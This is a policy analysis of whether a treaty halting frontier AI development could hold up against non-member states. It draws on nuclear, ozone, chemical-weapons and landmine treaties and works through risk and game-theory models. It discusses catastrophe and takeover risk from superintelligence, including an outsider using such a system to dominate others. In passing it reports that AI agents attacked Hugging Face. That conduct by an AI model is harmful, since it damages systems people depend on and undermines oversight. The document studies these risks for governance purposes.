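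CSIS lists Iraq, Libya, Iran, Syria and North Korea as members that pursued nuclear weapons covertly, and reports that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test in 1991. Four of the five are in the same region as Israel, although Iraq and Iran also feared each other. But no member has produced a nuclear weapon while under the treaty's inspections.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and left in January 2003. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that the treaty worked in this case because inspectors exposed the violations and gave other governments grounds to act. Those governments then failed to stop the programme. Laderman, Gough and colleagues (2026), in *DPRK Comparison to Historical and Current Nuclear Programmes*, find that North Korea needed only six tests over 11 years to go from a simple device to a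 claimed hydrogen bomb, partly because others had already worked out the technology. A shortage of plutonium and enriched uranium still limits how many weapons it can build, much as a shortage of chips would limit an AI project that copied known methods.

South Korea and Japan have not followed North Korea in building nuclear weapons, although polls show that most South Koreans would like their country to have them. Both countries rely on American protection.

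### Does membership cause restraint?

A country that never wanted nuclear weapons gives up nothing by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so members' good record may only reflect which countries chose to sign. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 statistical studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant link.

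Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may already be less likely to seek nuclear weapons, which makes the treaty's effect hard to measure. In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this by comparing members with non-members that were otherwise similar, including in how likely they were to join. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 1.14% for a member. CSIS considers this the most credible estimate so far and notes that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. But governments conceal their nuclear ambitions, so such a factor is possible.

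An AI agreement would have a worse version of this problem. Most governments could not train a frontier model anyway, so 150 signatures would be little evidence that the agreement worked. Its success would depend on what a few countries with large computing clusters did.

Two other findings favour signing an AI agreement before more countries build large training projects. A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative found that the nuclear rules discourage countries from starting programmes, but make those that already have one less likely to give it up. *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) finds that members are more likely to comply when they have seen fewer violations.

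Experts have often predicted the collapse of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, thought these forecasts took little account of research on why countries had given up nuclear weapons. But the treaty is under strain again. In May 2026 a third review conference in a row failed to agree on a final document, according to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), and the last draft no longer mentioned North Korea.

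### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The first signatories feared that factories would move to countries outside the agreement, so they banned imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990, and later banned exports of CFCs to them and imports of products containing CFCs. A non-member could be exempted from the bans if it showed that it obeyed the limits.

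The Montreal Protocol banned its members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty. This made staying out unattractive to anyone who wanted to trade with the rich countries, most of which had joined. China and India still held out, because they wanted cheap refrigeration for their growing populations. In 1990 members agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs of switching to other chemicals, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the UN had joined.

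Members of the Montreal Protocol have cheated, but atmospheric measurements can reveal it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal factories, and emissions fell.

An AI agreement could copy the fund and the trade ban, but the ban would be weaker because AI models, unlike refrigerators, can cross borders without passing through customs.

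### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids making, storing and using chemical weapons. It also bars members from selling non-members the chemicals most useful for making these weapons. Egypt and North Korea never signed, and Israel signed but never ratified. South Korea's defence ministry has estimated that North Korea holds 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. In 2017 two women killed Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of the North Korean leader, with the nerve agent VX at an airport in Malaysia.

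Syria did the most harm of any country outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria joined the treaty within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which members removed and destroyed. But it had not given up all its chemical weapons. International investigators concluded that Syrian government forces used sarin again in 2017, and members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, its successor promised to destroy whatever remained.

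The other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention nevertheless went on destroying their weapons, and the United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Britain accused Russia, a member, of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, but no country publicly rearmed in response. Gas is unreliable against soldiers with masks, and armies can retaliate with ordinary explosives instead.

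### Landmines

Some members of the Mine Ban Treaty have left because of a neighbour that never joined. The treaty forbids members to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. Until 2025 it worked fairly well without the great powers. Of its 162 members, 157 say they have no stockpile, and members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Even the United States, which never joined, largely followed the ban for years.

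Russia used mines on a huge scale after invading Ukraine in 2022. Between June and August 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave the required six months' notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines or more as members, according to ReliefWeb. Poland now plans to acquire almost 15 million, and Finland plans to start making a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

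Ukraine could not leave, because the treaty does not let a country withdraw while at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which is also not allowed, and it has since made and used mines. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian MP, said his country could not stay bound by rules that did not restrict its enemy, according to Mediafax's *O armă interzisă de zeci de ani revine în Europa*. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that members rejected the suspension but expressed only "regret" over the five withdrawals, and that five countries led by New Zealand complained that this was too weak. In December 2025 the American defence secretary lifted most of his country's limits on using mines.

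The five countries that withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty were only 3% of its members. But they were five of the eight members bordering Russia, and a sixth broke the ban. Of the eight, only Norway and Russia's ally Belarus still comply. Distance from the danger seems to have mattered a great deal. Lebanon is a partial exception because it joined in May 2026, in the middle of a war, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026).

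Russia had been outside the Mine Ban Treaty for 26 years before any member left, so its absence alone did not drive members out. They left once Russia became a military threat to them. The treaty's rule against leaving in wartime did not hold Ukraine to the ban, which suggests that the 12 months' notice in MIRI's draft agreement on AI may not hold members either.

### Why members kept to their promises

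Some treaties survived outsiders because the harm outsiders could cause was slow or local. A country that kept making CFCs would have damaged the ozone layer over decades, so members had time to persuade it. A landmine harms people near where it is buried. If an outsider's AI model could help only with cyberattacks, the harm might be limited enough for most members to tolerate. A superintelligence could threaten everyone at once, which would put every member in Finland's position.

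**Substitutes.** DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, could sell replacements for them, and armies could do without gas. Members of an AI agreement would keep their existing models, which are a good substitute for more advanced ones as long as nobody has anything much better. If outsiders pulled ahead, members would be giving up both profits and security, and their companies would lobby governments to leave the agreement.

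The commercial value of AI also makes a forbidden project easier to fund. Nuclear power is valuable too, but a power station is not itself a weapon. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that civilian programmes make secret weapons work easier to detect and make sanctions more costly. Dependence on members' chips might restrain AI outsiders in the same way. But a general AI model that a company sells to customers may itself be dangerous, so an outsider could earn money from the project that members wanted to stop.

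**Security guarantees** helped keep Japan and South Korea in the NPT, but they were not enough for the five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty, all NATO members. Such guarantees would be harder to give in an AI agreement. The NPT lets the United States keep the weapons it uses to protect its allies, whereas an AI agreement would stop it from training stronger models. The United States would then have no match for an outsider's superintelligence, and could only promise Japan that it would stop the outsider from building one.

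A nuclear test shakes the ground and illegal CFCs show up in air samples, but a training run is harder to detect because it gives off heat like any other computing. Members would often learn of a violation only when the outsider released or used the model, and by then it would be too late to prevent copying.

### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Critics of the comparison point to differences between AI and weapons. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, wrote in 2018 that AI was more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon. Armies, hospitals and shops all want it, which gives many more people a reason to resist limits. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argued in 2025 that limits on who can have powerful AI would be nearly unenforceable and would concentrate power in a few hands. They would rather make society better able to withstand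 misuse. Model weights are also easy to copy, whereas a country that steals a bomb design still has to make the nuclear material.

People who compare AI treaties to nuclear ones point out that advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce and come from a few suppliers. Mauricio Baker, a verification researcher cited earlier, concluded in 2023 that with enough preparation, the problems of checking an AI treaty could shrink to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed. The politics may also be similar. According to CSIS, China's first nuclear test in 1964 surprised the United States and the Soviet Union, and the two rivals worked together on the NPT partly because of it.

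The comparison with the NPT seems sound for chips, inspections and great-power bargaining, but much less so for how many failures members could accept. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons, and people still call the NPT a success because far fewer countries have them than Cold War forecasts suggested. *If Anyone Builds It* compares the danger of a single superintelligence built outside its draft treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that is right, a record as good as the NPT's would be a disaster, though a government that fears only better cyberattacks could be content with it.

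The NPT also had time to improve. France and China did not join until 1992, 22 years after it took effect, and inspectors gained much stronger powers only after they had missed Iraq's programme. On the estimates given earlier, China could train a model slightly larger than today's best in 6 to 18 months, so an AI agreement that started without China would need China to join much sooner.

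## Is it still rational for members to hold back?

Many people who think AI is dangerous still oppose an agreement to stop developing it, because they expect only careful developers to stop. A catastrophe would harm members and outsiders alike, so members would gain little from their caution if somebody else built the same system two years later. Stopping could even make things worse, because the governments most worried about AI are the most likely to sign, which leaves the least worried to build such a system first. MIRI concedes much of this in defending its own draft, and accepts that one careless project outside the agreement could cancel out every member's sacrifices.

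Members would also give up a means of defence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that well-built AI is likely to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

An invented example shows how strong the objection can be. Suppose a careful developer and a reckless one are racing, and the careful one has a 90% chance of finishing first. If the reckless one finishes first, the chance of a catastrophe is 30%. If the careful one stops, only the reckless one can cause a catastrophe, so stopping pays only if the reckless one is unlikely ever to finish:

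| Risk of catastrophe if the careful developer finishes first | Total risk if both race | Stopping pays if the reckless developer's chance of ever finishing is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 13% |
| 5% | 7.5% | 25% |
| 20% | 21% | 70% |
| 30% | 30% | 100% |

So the objection is strong only if careful developers are much safer than reckless ones. Mr Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, which puts him near the top of the table. MIRI's researchers think present methods would probably kill everyone no matter who used them, so they consider any delay worthwhile. Many experts fall in between. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

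### Harm from outsiders who never build a dangerous model

Outsiders can weaken an agreement without coming anywhere near a superintelligence. MIRI's account includes these ways:

| What the outsider does | How it hurts the agreement |
|---|---|
| Stays outside peacefully | Members must still pay to watch it, and at first there are few members to share the cost |
| Improves algorithms or chips | Smaller clusters become dangerous, so members have to monitor more of them |
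| Hosts members' secret research | Members stop trusting each other |
| Releases a model better than the members' own | Even running AI models inside member states becomes more dangerous |
| Lets its companies skip safety costs | Members' companies lose business and lobby against the agreement |
| Openly races for superintelligence | Members that doubt anyone can stop it may start racing too |

Companies outside the agreement have a further reason to take risks, because they would keep the profits from a more powerful model but would not pay for the damage if it caused a global disaster. MIRI expects this willingness to take risks to spread, because companies that are more responsible would be wary of competing with them.

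An open race is the most serious of these, because an outsider could break up the agreement even if its project was going to fail. Members would have to judge the project's chances from outside, and each would also have to guess what the others believed.

### A simple model of the risk

Suppose there are n outsiders, and each has a probability p of causing a catastrophe while the members hold back. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is:

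**Total risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

| Outsiders | If p is 0.1% | If p is 1% | If p is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 14% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 26% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 18% | 46% |

Scher and colleagues use 10% as a round figure for the risk from continuing to develop AI. If each outsider poses a 1% risk, members should therefore hold back when there are about ten outsiders or fewer. The limit is three outsiders if each poses a 3% risk, and about 100 if each poses a 0.1% risk.

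Some outsiders are much more dangerous than others, though. If one had an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe and 19 others had 0.1% each, the total would be 9.7%. Bringing the dangerous one into the agreement would reduce the total to 1.9%, while bringing in ten of the others would reduce it only to 8.8%. The number of holdouts therefore matters less than whether China is one of them.

p also depends on the length of the pause. If p is 1% over ten years, it would be about 3% over 30 years at the same yearly rate. MIRI's draft agreement could last for decades, so it needs a very low yearly risk from outsiders.

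The model leaves out four things, and they do not all favour the same side. One is that outsiders could also cause a catastrophe while members raced. Another is that members would presumably resume one day, with some risk remaining even after years of safety work. If R is the members' risk from racing now, R′ their risk from resuming later, and q each outsider's risk while members race, the two choices are equally dangerous when:

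**n = ln[(1 − R′) / (1 − R)] / ln[(1 − q) / (1 − p)]**

With R at 10% and p at 1%, the break-even number of outsiders is:

| Members' risk when they resume | Outsider's risk if members race: none | Outsider's risk if members race: 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 21 |
| 5% | 5 | 11 |

The two corrections nearly cancel out in the bottom right corner. But holding back would be better, however many outsiders there were, if members' progress gave outsiders so much to copy that they were at least as dangerous during a race as during a pause. That would be more likely if outsiders relied heavily on distillation and published weights.

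The third omission is that an outsider might build a powerful system safely and use it to dominate everyone else. Suppose members consider this half as bad as a catastrophe, and a pause creates a 10% chance of it. The pause would then add the equivalent of five percentage points of catastrophic risk. With five outsiders at 1% each, the total would rise from 4.9% to 9.9%, almost the same as the risk from racing. How bad domination would be is a political judgement, and a government that feared it as much as extinction would add ten points instead of five.

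Finally, outsiders' risks are probably linked, because many would start from the same open-weight models and read the same papers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody publishes a method that gives each outsider a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that outsiders pose no danger without it. Each outsider's average risk is still 1%, but the chance that at least one of 20 causes a catastrophe is 8.8%, compared with 18% if their risks were independent. The simple formula therefore overstates the total risk when outsiders share a cause of danger. But if the method did appear, members would face many dangerous projects at once.

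### Racing, free-riding and optimism

Three results from game theory help to explain why outsiders would keep going and when members would follow them.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a skill level and chooses how much safety to apply, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster, which would be equally bad for every team.

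The teams also have a level of enmity, e. At 0, a team is as happy to see a rival win safely as to win itself. At 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Suppose each team knows the other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ. It would gain slightly less than s − Δ by winning, against s(1 − e) by letting the leader win. The leader can therefore be just safe enough that overtaking isn't worthwhile:

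**s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1**

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 40%, and at 0.3 the leader can be completely safe. A large lead and low enmity make caution rational. Members that stop training lose some of their lead every month, so they would need either a large lead at the start or a way to reduce enmity, such as sharing the benefits of AI with outsiders.

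The paper also found that adding teams can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Information about skill can also raise the danger, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to cut corners. This is a problem for an agreement that relies on inspection, because members need to know how close a holdout is, but finding out that it was close could tempt them to drop their own precautions.

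In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett looked for agreements that no member would want to leave and no outsider would want to join, since no world government can make states keep their promises. He found that such an agreement can have many members only when cooperation achieves little more than countries would achieve on their own.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose 20 countries can each pay 10 to cut pollution, and each cut is worth 4 to every country. If three countries cut, each gets 12 for a cost of 10, a gain of 2. If one of them left, the other two would get only 8 each and would stop cutting too. The country that left would lose its gain of 2, so none of the three wants to leave. But a fourth country gets 12 at no cost by staying out, and would gain only 6 by joining. The agreement therefore stays at three members, although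 each of the 20 countries would gain 70 if they all cut.

If each cut were worth only 0.6, an agreement would need at least 17 members to be worthwhile. The agreement would be large, but each member would gain just 0.2.

For AI, this suggests that a treaty with 190 members might commit them to very little. But AI differs from pollution in that three countries that cut pollution still do some good, whereas three that stop training may achieve nothing if a fourth builds a superintelligence. Eradicating smallpox posed a similar problem, since the disease could return as long as any country still had it. In that situation, each country has a good reason to do its part if it expects the others to do theirs, so reassuring countries that the others will comply matters more than punishing those that don't.

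An agreement between the United States and China could satisfy Barrett's condition. If either left, the other would start training again, so neither would gain much by leaving. The condition would not hold if either country expected to win before the other could catch up, or did not believe that superintelligence was dangerous.

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the third result in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether it would do good, the action happens if even one of them thinks it would. The most optimistic person therefore decides. The larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody makes a mistake, even if everyone means well.

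If a project would be harmful and each group independently has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 23% with five groups and 64% with 20. Outsiders can therefore be dangerous without being reckless or hostile. Members could reduce the danger by sharing evidence of accidents with outsiders, since optimistic groups might change their minds. The paper suggests that people in this position should consider the whole group's judgement before acting.

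The same logic applies to members, because MIRI's draft would let any one of them attack a project unilaterally. If many governments have that right, the most alarmed one decides whether to attack, and it is more likely than the others to be wrong. A vote before any attack would help, but it would take time.

A game-theory preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, models the present situation more directly, with a leader and a laggard. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in the New Indian Express, the outcome depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The column concludes that Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more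 afraid of a catastrophe, and that cutting its chip supply won't end it. The claim about chips seems too strong, because chip supply affects the gap, which is one of the model's variables. But a laggard that feared a catastrophe would stop for its own reasons, so members would have less need to watch it.

### How companies and governments reason

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it changed that policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is similar to the race model, in which a leader with a small lead and a hostile rival has little room for caution. But the problem is hard to escape if every company waits for a large lead before pausing, because at most one of them can have such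 a lead.

In September *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing development without stopping it. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries would coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Mr Amodei's reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for safety work.

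If the earlier estimates by Scher and colleagues are right, a full American halt would not give Mr Amodei the time he wants, but one that included China might. His essay lists a full pause as the last of four possible levels of cooperation with China, according to The New Indian Express. He also wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, and backs tighter controls on chips and distillation. Anthropic has separately argued that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules for AI.

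President Trump rejected the call within days and described fear of AI as a "hoax". "Whoever wins AI, wins", he said. His Treasury secretary, Mr Bessent, said nothing else would matter if China took the lead. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. In the race model, these statements correspond to enmity close to its maximum, where a leader takes the most risks. None of them addresses the chance of a disaster if the United States wins.

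The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Mr Amodei. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had already proposed a standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, the Indian outlet ETV Bharat reported in September. But one company's delay does not affect its competitors. Mr Zuckerberg's position leaves each company to decide for itself when to stop, and the unilateralist's curse predicts that the most optimistic one will go ahead.

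China's state press was hostile for a different reason. Global Times, which Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global rule-making. Beijing has little reason to agree to a proposal that asks China to slow down while preserving the American lead.

Mr Amodei went further on 30 November, in the second part of his essay. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and said it might extend the delay. When a new model advances the frontier, the company now also waits 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for safety work. Mr Amodei wants American law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. But he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first,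 its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely.

Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought the plan's 14 days absurdly short. Even over six generations of models, it would add only 12 weeks. Representative Greg Casar called for Congress to pass the bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed to ban superintelligence outright, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asked whether Mr Amodei would support an indefinite pause if it included everyone. If he would, his objection is about outsiders, and a treaty could answer it. If not, his objection depends on a belief that companies can build powerful AI safely, which Mowshowitz did not find explained in the essay.

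Competition has so far limited how much anyone holds back alone. METR found in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. On the day of Mr Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human ability, which would still permit building one (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Employees of AI companies had asked in July for tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once (Fortune, 2026). Barrett's work would support roughly this approach, because each company could then slow down without losing ground to the others.

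### Rules that could keep restraint worthwhile

A treaty can make restraint conditional, so that no government has to stop alone or keep holding back after the reasons for stopping have gone. Each way of doing this creates its own problems.

The simplest is to require a minimum number of members before the treaty takes effect. A government can then sign without being bound until enough others have joined. For AI, the treaty could count computing power instead of countries. But on the shares given earlier, countries other than China together hold about 90% of the world's AI computing power, so only a threshold above 90% would guarantee that China had joined. Any group of countries with a tenth of the computing power could then block the treaty. It would be simpler to name the United States and China as states that must join.

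Requiring named states to ratify a treaty before it takes effect gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries, and 30 years later it has still not taken effect because nine of them have not ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases used a threshold based on emissions, and after the United States refused to ratify it, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. The European Union backed Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization in 2004, and Russia ratified the protocol that year. With an AI treaty, companies could also keep training models and buying chips while governments waited for it to take effect. Members could agree to a temporary freeze while they waited, but the first to sign would again be stopping alone.

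Thresholds could also change as outsiders make progress. MIRI's draft lets the technical body lower the training limits immediately if delay would be a security risk, and the change stands for 30 days unless the Executive Council objects. This would help if an outsider published a much more efficient training method. But lower limits restrict members more, so each advance by outsiders would give members another reason to leave.

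Members might instead want to raise their limits when an outsider gets close. The 1936 naval treaty between Britain, France and the United States limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but allowed 16-inch guns if Japan refused to sign, which it did. In 1938, after Japan would not say whether it was building larger ships, the three raised the tonnage limit to 45,000. They could respond without abandoning the treaty, but Japan's secrecy was enough to loosen the treaty's limits. Under a similar clause in an AI treaty, the fastest outsider's progress would determine how far members could go. Companies that wanted to resume training would have a reason to exaggerate what outsiders could do.

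A limit based on what models can do might need fewer changes than a limit on FLOP. Mr Amodei prefers to block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, but he has not proposed the levels. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* notes that OpenAI has suggested tracking progress by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity would be a poor limit on its own, because a developer could hold it steady and still make a model much more capable through post-training.

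Members could also slow down only as far as they can while staying ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could probably slow down in this way and keep its lead, partly because Chinese companies gain so much from following American ones. Its estimate of that gain is close to the Institute for Progress's but builds partly on it, so it is not independent confirmation.

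The copying model used earlier for a full stop gives a way to check the argument. L is again the follower's lag in months, and s is the share of its speed that comes from copying. If the leader slows to a fraction v of its old speed, the lead settles at:

**G = L × (v − (1 − s)) / s**

With a starting lead of six months, measured in progress at the old pace:

| Share of the follower's speed from copying | Lead if members go at three-quarters speed | Lead if members go at half speed |
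|---|---|---|
| None | Lost eventually | Lost eventually |
| Half | 3 months | None |
| Three quarters | 4 months | 2 months |
| Nine tenths | 4.3 months | 2.7 months |

So members could slow down considerably and stay ahead, provided followers depend heavily on copying. But if they stopped completely, they would eventually lose the lead unless followers got all their speed from copying.

A retained lead makes it less risky for the leader to hold back, but it gives other countries less reason to join. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a lead in AI means, how a slightly better model would become military domination, and how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Members would have to keep building stronger models to stay ahead, and the theft of one would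 end their lead overnight. In the race model, the leader can be cautious because it is ahead, but the enmity its lead causes could remove that freedom.

Finally, members could agree in advance when the limits would end. MIRI's draft would end them once the world could build superintelligence safely, so somebody would have to decide when that was. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, an AI entrepreneur, who complained that Mr Amodei's plan devotes pages to controlling AI and none to controlling the officials who would exercise that control. The same complaint applies to the two-member council in MIRI's draft, where either the United States or China could keep the halt in place for its own advantage.

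A fixed end date would avoid that argument, but members would spend the last months preparing to race. As the end approached, the others would soon be unable to punish a member by leaving, so each would have less reason to obey the rules. Its rivals would expect that and might cheat earlier. An open-ended agreement is more stable in this respect, because a member that cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation. But that threat works only if the others will still be able to respond. A government that believed a superintelligence would give it permanent control might not fear losing the agreement.

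Members could also agree to end their restraints if an outsider came within a certain distance of the frontier. This would reassure a government that feared being overtaken, but any member that wanted to leave would have a reason to secretly help an outsider reach that point. Inspectors would also have to watch for such help, and ending the restraints would need more evidence than one member's intelligence report.
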